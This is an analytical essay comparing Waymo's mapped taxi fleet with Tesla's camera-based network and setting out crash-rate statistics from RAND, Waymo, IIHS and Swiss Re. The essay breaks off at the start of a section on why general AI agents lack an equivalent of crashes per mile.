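Driving gives a system very little time to react. At 30 miles an hour a car covers 13.4 metres a second. If a child steps out 20 metres ahead and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs about 12.8 metres to stop. That leaves 7.2 metres, or roughly half a second, to detect the child and decide to brake. A language model that takes ten seconds to answer is too slow for this, though the same delay hardly matters in most office work.

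Driving also allows no second attempt after a collision, whereas a coding agent can often undo a failure and try again. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of its attempts, and a test reliably identifies the failures without doing any harm. Three independent attempts then produce at least one success 99.2 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2³). *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that returns agents to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. Agents benefit from retrying only where something detects the failure and the environment can be restored, which is common in programming and rare in correspondence.

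A self-driving car shares the road with other people, and it can't ask them to wait while it works out what they mean to do. Traffic rules help only to the extent that people follow them. A cyclist may swerve, a driver may run a red light, and a drunk pedestrian may do something the software didn't predict.

Finally, driving relies on abilities that are unusually hard to build into machines. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do poorly at things people find easy, such as moving about, and well at things people find hard, such as chess. They attribute this to evolution, which refined the skills our ancestors needed to survive. If so, some of the delay in self-driving cars came from the difficulty of seeing and moving, abilities that an agent processing invoices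 hardly needs. A household robot needs both for many more kinds of action than a car does.

### Which way each feature biases the comparison

People draw two inferences from driving. The first is that narrow systems can do other open-ended work because they can drive taxis. The second is that other work will take as long to automate as driving did. A feature that makes driving easier than another job weakens the first inference and suggests that the other job could take even longer to automate. A feature that makes driving harder does the opposite.

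- The small number of control variables makes driving much easier than housework. For software the lack of smoothness matters more, and it also makes driving the easier job.
- The externally set goal makes driving easier than all three alternatives, and it is the best reason to doubt that the success of narrow taxis carries over to them.
- Shared rules make driving easier than an assistant's work among strangers. They give it little advantage over programming, where other software follows its rules more strictly than drivers follow theirs.
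- Short, self-contained trips make driving easier than any job in which old mistakes pile up.
- Fast feedback works in both directions. It lets a car correct its steering before an error grows, and it gives engineers plenty of data, but events that unfold this quickly also leave no time for deliberation or a second attempt. For programming in particular, that lack of time makes the slow progress of driving a pessimistic guide.
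- The safe stop makes driving easier than work with payments, promises or live systems. An agent that edits a copy of some code can stop even more safely than a car can.
- Sensing makes driving harder than work on files, which a computer can read exactly. It makes driving easier than work that depends on the unstated wishes of people elsewhere.
- Clear measures of success make driving easier than an assistant's or a household robot's work, and somewhat easier than programming, where tests cover only part of what the user wanted.

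These features don't all matter equally, because engineers can change some of them. They can give an agent a copy to work on, hold its payments until someone checks them, and limit it to approved suppliers. Each measure makes office work more like driving. The goal is harder to change without making the agent less useful.

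## Mapped taxi fleets and general driving networks compared

Engineers choose a car's operating domain, and Waymo and Tesla have widened theirs in opposite ways. Waymo removed the driver early in a small area it knew well, and has since enlarged that area. Tesla sold customers a system that drives almost anywhere while a person watches, and is now trying to remove that person. Both companies want a driverless taxi, so comparing them is roughly a natural experiment, in which no researcher assigns the treatments.

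Waymo's approach should win if careful preparation of particular places is the best way to handle rare situations, and Tesla's should win if a single network with enough experience of all kinds of road handles them better. In that case, Tesla should expand quickly, because a network that can already drive anywhere needs little preparation for the next city.

### How Waymo adds a city

1. Waymo makes a detailed map. Besides giving the map to the cars as an input, Waymo uses it to get an early start on validating the software for the new streets.
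2. People drive there. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, describe the usual practice as recording human driving in the new city and tuning the software on it. They cite Waymo's human-driven test rides in Tokyo.
3. Waymo adapts its foundation model into three large "teacher" models. One drives, one simulates traffic and one, the Critic, looks for bad driving. The teachers are too big to run in a car, so smaller "student" models learn to reproduce what they do, and a student does the driving on the road.
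4. The student practises in simulation. Replaying a recording is of limited use, because the other cars in it ignore whatever the software does. In Waymo's "closed-loop" simulator they react, so if the software brakes hard, the car behind brakes too.
5. The taxis open to the public inside a boundary, which Waymo then extends. Its Los Angeles service dates from 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*, it covered about 210 square miles in November 2026, when Waymo added three more neighbourhoods. The city's main airport was still outside.
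6. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo generates a better response to each case, trains on it, and tests the new version in simulation before releasing it.

The fourth step now also draws on data from outside driving. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator that Waymo adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Most companies train their simulators only on what their own cars have recorded, which leaves out situations the cars haven't encountered. Waymo's engineers can type a request for a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road, and the model produces matching camera and lidar data. Waymo doesn't report how much practice in these generated scenes improves driving around real obstacles, and the scenes may contain errors that matter for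 driving.

### How Tesla removes the supervisor

Teslas have no lidar, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes the Cybercab, the company's purpose-built taxi, as relying on eight cameras that feed video to a neural network. Tesla once used separate hand-written modules, which were easier to debug. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company moved away from them because "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A network that learns from human driving can pick up such judgements, such as how much room to give a cyclist, without anyone writing them down.

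1. Tesla sells customers a Level 2 feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) put active subscriptions at 1.74 million in October 2026.
2. The customers' cars collect data wherever their owners go. They had driven 8 billion miles on FSD by February 2026, more than 3 billion of them in cities, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026).
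3. Tesla trains the network on this material and then adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the software improves by trial and error. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) describes an upgrade to this stage that was meant to improve its handling of long-tail cases.
4. In June 2025 Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin. An employee rode in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene, as Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, describes.
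5. In January 2026 Tesla began to run some taxis without the employee. By September it had withdrawn the monitors from most of its service outside the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026).

Tesla and Waymo disagree about which miles are most useful for training a car. In January 2026 Musk estimated that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of training data, because the rarest situations only turn up in very large samples. Waymo calls the improvement of a driver-assistance product a "false summit". It argues that supervised miles can't replace its own driverless ones, because human supervisors handle some of the situations a car most needs to face alone.

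Both claims look too strong. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year to drive the next 10 million, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. When Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public in 2020, it had tens of millions of miles of experience. Tesla had several hundred times as much when it began driverless rides. Lidar and maps presumably made up for some of Waymo's missing data. But Tesla did get from a driver-assistance product to taxis with nobody in the front seats, so driver assistance was at least a step toward driverless taxis, even if it made them seem closer than they were.

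Musk's figure of 10 billion miles has also been partly tested, and reaching it did not by itself remove the technical obstacles to expanding the taxi service. By October 2026, FSD had covered more than 16 billion kilometres, or about 10 billion miles, according to iXBT's *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026). On 21 October, Elluswamy said that the main obstacles to expansion were still technical and might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026).

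Wayve, a British company, argues that its single foundation model adapts more easily to new cities. In 2025 it took its cars on a tour of 500 cities. Wang and colleagues interpret Wayve's results as showing that a large model can drive without local data in cities that resemble its training data, but still needs data from local human drivers where traffic behaves very differently. Apollo Go, the taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, is more like Waymo. It uses lidar and detailed maps, and operates inside bounded parts of Wuhan and other cities.

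### Miles, cities and vehicles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver or safety monitor in the car), according to its published safety data. The Los Angeles Times counted 15 US cities with Waymo service on 3 November, up from 14 two months earlier. According to press reports late in the year, Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

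Tesla's fleet drove about 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October 2026 with no safety employee aboard. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) repeats this figure and the totals for each city from Tesla's own safety report.

| Area | Waymo, to the end of June 2026 | Tesla, 22 January to 18 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | none |
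| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | none without a safety driver |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | none |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 2.12 million |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | none |
| Dallas | not listed | 0.61 million |
| Houston | not listed | 0.23 million |
| Orlando, Tampa and Miami | not listed | 0.16 million |

Austin is the only place where both companies list miles. Waymo's total there is ten times Tesla's, even though its count stops almost four months earlier. The miles in Waymo's five areas add up to its overall total of 271.3 million, so that total apparently omits any miles driven in newer cities. About 95 per cent of Tesla's driverless miles were in Texas.

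Tesla's growth has been much faster, as expected from a small start. On 22 July, Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that the fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles. It passed a million on 3 September. On 2 December, Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that it wasn't clear whether this included supervised rides or testing from before the paid service began.

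The growth rate alone doesn't show whether Tesla counted supervised miles. Driverless miles rose by a factor of 3.1 in the 45 days to 18 October, and another 45 days at the same rate would bring the total to about 9.7 million on 2 December, so the claim is plausible without any supervised miles. But Tesla also had supervised miles that could have inflated the count. Its paid rides had covered about 2.4 million miles by the end of June, according to *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026). Three weeks later, Tesla's unsupervised total was only 380,000 miles, so at least 2 million of the paid miles had a monitor or driver in the car.

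Vehicle counts are just as uncertain. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reported that an analyst asked Tesla in July 2026 why its fleet was still "in the dozens". On 25 October the Texas register listed 970 Tesla taxis, by Tesla Mag's count, though a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. In early December a crowd-sourced tracker put the whole fleet above 1,300.

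If one network could already drive anywhere, Tesla should have been adding cities nearly as fast as it could ship cars. Its service without monitors grew from one metropolitan area to six in about six months. But Tesla had planned to reach seven new areas by the end of June, and two of those, Phoenix and Las Vegas, were still marked "soon" in late October. Musk had also told investors that the service would reach half the US population by the end of 2025. Waymo opened in San Diego, Tampa, Las Vegas and Denver over the summer of 2026. On this evidence, preparing each city doesn't slow Waymo as much as Tesla's argument predicts.

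### The two methods converge

Tesla's driverless service, like Waymo's, runs only within set limits. Tesla's first-quarter report describes expanding the "unsupervised operation area" in Austin, and testing and permit work in each new metropolitan area before launch. Live in the Future quotes a Reuters report that the new areas, such as those in Houston and Miami, were in "less-trafficked neighborhoods outside the city centers". In September the taxis ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. Tesla's plans for the end of 2026 extended the operating domain to round-the-clock service, faster roads and a wider range of weather. Tesla wants to add customers' own cars to the taxi network from about the second quarter of 2027, and they too will have to fit its operating zones.

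Waymo has given up much of the hand-built structure that people associate with it. Understanding AI traces the change to EMMA, a research model Waymo described in 2024 that used Gemini to turn camera images directly into a driving path. EMMA handled complicated scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash, much better than older modular software did, but it needed a lot of computing power and was poor at judging where things were. For these reasons, the similar model in Waymo's current cars only supplies hints to a faster network.

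The disagreement over end-to-end driving has also narrowed. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how its network is structured. When the system plans a bad path in training, the correction passes back through every part of it, so the part that detects objects learns to output whatever helps the part that plans. Waymo trains its three-part system this way, and so do Tesla and Wayve, but they describe their systems as single networks.

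Waymo and Wayve still disagree about how to check a driving network. Waymo's network also produces output that an engineer can read, such as a list of the objects around the car, so its staff can test whether it missed a fire hydrant separately from whether it steered well. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calls a single undivided network "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale, a view that suits his company. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", which the company hasn't explained in detail. Understanding AI suggests that both sides exaggerate the difference, and that Wayve will need more parts that it can test separately as it nears a commercial service.

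Karpathy still prefers Tesla's route, which he called "a much more scalable approach" in an interview excerpted in strangecosmos's *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*. He could be right about the cost of each car, since cameras are cheap, but a lower cost doesn't remove the boundary.

### Learning a new city from its map

The case for Tesla's approach assumes that moving a mapped service to a new city is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues tested which part of the move requires local human driving. They started with a policy (the program that chooses a vehicle's moves) that had learned by imitating recorded drivers in Boston, and adapted it to Singapore, where people drive on the left. The method, which they call NOMAD, works as follows:

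1. Build a simulator of Singapore from its lane map, speed limits and rough traffic density, with no recordings of local drivers.
2. Place cars on the map, each with a starting point and a goal. The researchers generated 25,600 such scenes.
3. Let copies of the same policy drive all the cars, a technique called self-play. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
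4. Keep the driving human. Training maximises *R* − 0.08 × *D*, where *R* is the reward term from step 3 and *D* measures how far the new policy has moved from the Boston one. *D* rises most when the new policy stops making moves that the Boston policy considered likely.

The test used recorded Singapore scenes, each nine seconds long, and counted how often a car reached its goal in time. Without adaptation, the Boston policy succeeded in 42 per cent of scenes. A policy that imitated 3,200 scenes of Singapore driving succeeded in 55 per cent. The NOMAD policies succeeded in 87 to 94 per cent, depending on how strongly the researchers favoured success over human-like driving. Most of the gain came from staying on the road. Cars left it in 36 per cent of scenes before adaptation and in 0.9 per cent afterwards.

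When the researchers gave the Boston policy the same extra practice in a simulated Boston instead, it improved much less in Singapore, so the benefit came largely from the Singapore map. Adding recordings of Singapore drivers to training that already used the map improved the results only modestly, because the map, which is cheap to get, had replaced most of what the recordings would have taught. This undermines the argument that a mapped service must expand slowly. The Boston result also suggests that more practice in one city isn't enough to make the skill learned there general.

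These results do not show that the policy could drive a real car in Singapore. The simulator gives each car the exact positions of its neighbours, so the policy does not have to detect them. After adaptation, 0.7 per cent of the nine-second scenes still involved a collision, and at that rate a car driving continuously would collide nearly three times an hour. Recorded human drivers scored only 88 per cent when replayed through the same simulator, so the score is a crude measure of driving. Wang and colleagues, whose lead author receives funding from Waymo, describe the method as an efficient way to adapt a policy and do not claim that it is ready for the road.

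Wang and colleagues cite a scaling study which found that driving policies trained by imitation need much larger and more varied datasets to become robust, because small errors compound. They also cite work by Cornelisse and Vinitsky, whose self-play agents reached more than 99 per cent of their goals after practising on thousands of Waymo scenes. Waymo claims that its few large models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models (rules that relate error to the amount of data and computing), but its posts include no curve from which to predict the next improvement. All these results concern driving experience, so they don't indicate how much a driving model gains from learning about other things.

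### Confounds

The gap between Waymo and Tesla can't be attributed to their training methods, because the companies differ in many other ways. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, so if Tesla's cars struggle in fog, the cause may be their sensors rather than their training. Waymo began in 2009 and spent many years on methods that newer companies could skip. California's permit rules require a safety driver in Tesla's Bay Area cars, so Tesla has no driverless miles on streets where Waymo has driven 82 million. The companies have also spent different amounts on different things, and Tesla's taxi business competes for money with its cars, batteries and robots.

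Tesla's and Waymo's miles are not alike. Of Tesla's 3.1 million, 28 per cent were at night and under 4 per cent in rain, and in October the company still listed faster roads among its plans. Tesla's safety report includes crashes that happened while a remote operator was controlling the car, so its "driverless" miles may occasionally include remote driving. Waymo's published total counts miles without a human driver in the car, including any on which the car requested help.

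Even a fair race between Waymo and Tesla would teach us nothing about general scope, because neither company's taxis have it. Waymo does use more general training than Tesla, contrary to the popular picture of Waymo as the narrow system and Tesla as the general one. Tesla's data come from a far wider range of roads, but its customers' cars still record only driving. Waymo uses Gemini in the car and Genie 3 in the simulator, and both learned mostly from material unrelated to taxis. If training explained Waymo's lead, that would be evidence for general training. But Waymo's Phoenix service predates both models, and lidar or the earlier start could explain the lead just as well.

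Waymo showed that a driverless taxi doesn't need billions of miles of customer data. Tesla showed that one doesn't need lidar, at least in quieter districts and over a few million miles, which are too few to judge the risk of rare, serious crashes well. Neither company has shown that one network can drive anywhere without supervision. Testing that would require a customer's car to drive itself, with nobody supervising, on roads its maker had not approved in advance. Tesla's plan for 2027 doesn't include such a test, since customers' cars will join the taxi service inside its zones.

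## Crash statistics: how driverless cars were shown to be safer

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet must drive before its record can show that it is safer than human drivers. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

### How many miles are enough

The simplest case is a fleet that kills nobody, and the reasoning is the same as for the ten-mile demonstration drive without a mistake. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile, *p*, was 1.09 × 10^−8. A fleet exactly that dangerous would get through *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which for 95 per cent confidence must fall to 5 per cent:

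(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3.0 / *p* ≈ 275 million miles

The fleet has to drive without a death for a distance over which average drivers would have had about three deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A modest improvement takes far longer to show. Suppose a fleet is 20 per cent safer than people, whose death rate is *H* per mile. Over *n* miles we'd expect *Hn* deaths with human drivers and 0.8*Hn* with the fleet, a gap of 0.2*Hn*. Counts of rare events vary by chance, typically by about their square root, which here is √(0.8*Hn*). Kalra and Paddock require the gap to be about 2.49 times this variation, which gives a 5 per cent risk of declaring a fleet safer when it isn't and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 20 per cent improvement. Solving for *Hn* gives about 124, so the test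 has to run for 11 billion miles, by which point people would have had 124 deaths and the fleet about 99.

Halving the improvement to be shown roughly quadruples the distance required, so showing a 5 per cent improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. Injuries and minor crashes are more common than deaths, so improvements in them take fewer miles to show. A 20 per cent improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

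Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND's method, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when a fleet has had few crashes. He used an exact method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. By this method, a fleet would need only millions of miles in California, the United States and China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where human drivers have very few fatal crashes.

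Young is right that RAND's use of the normal distribution fails when deaths are few. For a fleet 95 per cent safer than people, RAND's formula gives only about 31 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet no safer than people would have a 71 per cent chance of killing nobody. But the normal distribution works well enough for a 20 per cent improvement, where the fleet has about 99 deaths. Young gets a smaller answer mainly because he considers fleets that almost never kill anyone, and RAND's figure for a fleet with no deaths, 275 million miles, is also in the "millions". Both methods imply that a company needs far fewer miles to show a very large improvement than to show a small one.

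### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside benchmark rates for human drivers in the same areas. The comparison covers 271.3 million rider-only miles. Rates in the table are per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
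| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 94.8 per cent. The benchmark must therefore predict about 58 crashes (55 / 0.948), which leaves 3 for Waymo. The city rates imply the same total, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

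Although three is a small number of crashes, chance is very unlikely to explain the whole reduction. A fleet that has had three serious crashes could plausibly have a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance (the exact 95 per cent interval), and even 8.8 is 85 per cent below 58. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. A larger uncertainty is whether 58 is the right number.

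### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

1. It takes state records of police-reported crashes, and state estimates of miles driven, for the counties where its taxis operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars drive 100 miles each and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A taxi fleet's record is of the second kind. Anyone who compares it with crashes per mile makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.
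3. It adds injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which a federal study puts at 32 per cent of the total. It does this only for the any-injury benchmark, so the other two probably understate how often people crash.
4. It weights each part of a county by how much its taxis drive there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault, and rates each one by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the taxi. It uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious. If it can't get the report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown", so the count of three serious crashes could rise.

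The correction for unreported crashes is the step most open to dispute, but removing it shrinks Waymo's advantage only from 82 per cent to 74 per cent, as the any-injury benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.6. Reviewers have also examined the general method, which Waymo applied to 56.7 million miles in an earlier journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

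The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is a fair measure of what happens when taxis replace ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show whether a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it can't make that comparison with crash rates because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also can't adjust for the time of day. People crash more per mile late at night, so if the taxis drive more at night than most people do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's real advantage is larger.

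### The count by IIHS

Waymo chose the benchmark, so an independent count is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, starts with company reports filed under the Standing General Order. Since 2021, this order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects, and until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact. One company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Few human drivers would call the police about that, so comparing the raw reports with police records of human crashes makes automated cars look much worse than they are.

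The three researchers reduced 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents. They then removed those that happened off public roads, those where a person was driving the self-driving car, and those that weren't really crashes, which left 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They kept the 159 for which the answer was "yes" or "maybe". Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

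The coders' judgements seem fairly reliable, since the companies' reports mentioned police involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes coded "yes" and only 16 per cent of those coded "no". If anything, the coders counted too many crashes against the automated cars, because the police apparently never heard about many of the ones they included.

Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in those years and had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 on surface streets in the same urban areas, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent interval 60 to 75). It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', but Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over that distance. With one crash,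 Waymo's rate would have been 48 per cent lower than the human rate.

The 68 per cent is lower than Waymo's own figures partly because it covers crashes of every severity. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes, they found 81 per cent fewer, almost the same as Waymo's 82 per cent over a longer period. But the two results use very different human injury rates, 1.49 and 3.77 per million miles respectively. The table compares them by city. Its last column removes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes by multiplying the benchmark by 0.68.

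| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for nearly the whole gap. A large gap remains in San Francisco, probably mostly because of geography. IIHS compared the taxis with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's taxis then worked roughly within the city of San Francisco. Waymo compares its taxis with drivers on the dense streets where the taxis work.

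San Francisco's police may also record fewer minor crashes, which is probably why IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer crashes there. Injury crashes made up 53 per cent of human drivers' crashes in San Francisco's police data, but only 29 per cent in Phoenix's. If we leave out injury crashes, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was slightly higher than people's, at 1.25 against 1.12. Either the taxis had at least as many minor bumps as people did, or people's minor bumps never reached the police, and we can't tell which from IIHS's data.

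According to Quartz (2026), critics have asked for more independent evaluation because so much of the data comes from Waymo. The IIHS study meets that request for the crash counts and the rates for human drivers, but IIHS still had to use Waymo's own mileage.

### Insurance claims and types of crash

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on the police or on a researcher's reading of a crash report. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers and found 76 per cent fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims over the first 3.8 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the results of a second study, which found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. These were reductions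 of 88 and 92 per cent, which implies that human drivers would have had roughly 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

Waymo's taxis are fairly new cars with modern safety equipment, which might explain some of their advantage. Swiss Re therefore also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions barely changed, at 86 and 90 per cent. But Waymo took part in the research, so the study is not independent.

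The same researcher's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types between automated and human-driven cars. This can't show which cars crash more often, but it can include every company that files federal reports. Jang used a language model to sort the written crash descriptions into types, then compared the driverless crashes of 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

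Under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried, two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the driverless share was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was between 0.19 and 0.56 times. In rear-end crashes, the automated car seldom ran into the other vehicle.

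Waymo's figures show the same pattern. It reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against a benchmark of 72. But it had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48 per cent below the benchmark of 169. A careful car can avoid running a red light or leaving the road, but it can do much less to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

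The language model's sorting matched the crash type coded in the federal data 74 per cent of the time. The model also tended to follow the companies' accounts of which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the damage records for the rear-end result.

Jang also measured how much Waymo and its rivals benefit from driving empty cars, which have nobody inside to be hurt. About half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. People were injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes that met Jang's severity threshold, compared with 66 per cent of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. They probably account for some of Waymo's lower injury rate too, but not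 for the airbag result, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

### Tesla's record as a small sample

If Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles applied to Tesla's taxis, a fleet exactly as safe as the average human driver would have 0.65 serious crashes on average over 3.1 million miles. Its chance of having none would be e^(−0.65), or about 52 per cent. By the reasoning behind RAND's 275 million miles, Tesla would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it beats the benchmark.

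Waymo has been in the same position in Atlanta. Waymo (2026) calculated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the first 5.4 million miles its cars drove there. By the end of June, the expected number had risen to 1.9, so a fleet as safe as the average human driver would still have had a 15 per cent chance of no serious crashes.

Less severe injuries are more common, so it takes fewer miles to learn from them. According to the headline of Tesla Mag's article, nobody was hurt in Tesla's 3.1 million miles. At IIHS's rate for human drivers in Austin, 1.42 injury crashes per million miles, we would expect about 4.4 injury crashes over that distance, and the chance of none would be only 1.2 per cent. This is reasonable evidence in Tesla's favour if the company counted minor injuries to people outside its cars and if its taxis drove on streets of average risk. The second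 condition is doubtful, because the taxis have worked in quieter districts and for limited hours.

### Deaths, freeways and missing miles

Nobody has yet shown that driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. In IIHS's data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so there was a one-in-three chance of its having none. Over 271 million miles, the expected number rises to six. Having none over that distance would be strong evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than that of human drivers, but having two would not quite rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

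Waymo cites a simulation study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver.

Waymo's published crash rates cover cities that get little snow, and leave out freeways, where it has driven few miles. In IIHS's data, 22 per cent of human drivers' crashes happened on interstates and freeways. Each new software release also changes the driver whose risk an insurer is trying to price. Jang calculates that, when setting a rate for a city, insurers should give that city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, and base the rest of the estimate on Waymo's record elsewhere.

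We know Waymo's crash rate because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's sample included 41 possibly reportable driverless crashes involving Cruise, but IIHS couldn't calculate a rate. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's figures shouldn't be taken to represent the whole industry. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location, and to record separately whether a person was supervising.

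Crash rates also leave out dangerous mistakes that hurt no one. Smart Cities Dive lists Waymo taxis that drove into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles. The taxi that passed the school bus in Austin hit nobody, so none of these rates include it.

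## Why general agents have no equivalent of crashes per mile

Waymo can compare its taxis' injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers, but nobody can do the same for an AI agent that repairs software or answers email. Better record-keeping would help, but a crash rate also relies on five features of driving:

1. Drivers share a unit of exposure. A mile is the same length whoever drives it, and one long trip is roughly equivalent to several short ones.
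2. People agree on the bad event. Police, insurers and drivers rarely dispute whether an airbag went off.
3. A human benchmark exists, because state governments record crashes and estimate miles driven.
4. Conditions stay roughly stable, so last year's rate is a fair guide to next year's.
5. Failures are close to independent. A crash in Phoenix doesn't make one in Atlanta more likely, so each is a separate piece of evidence.

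Waymo calculates its margins of error from the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate.

### A unit, a bad event and a benchmark

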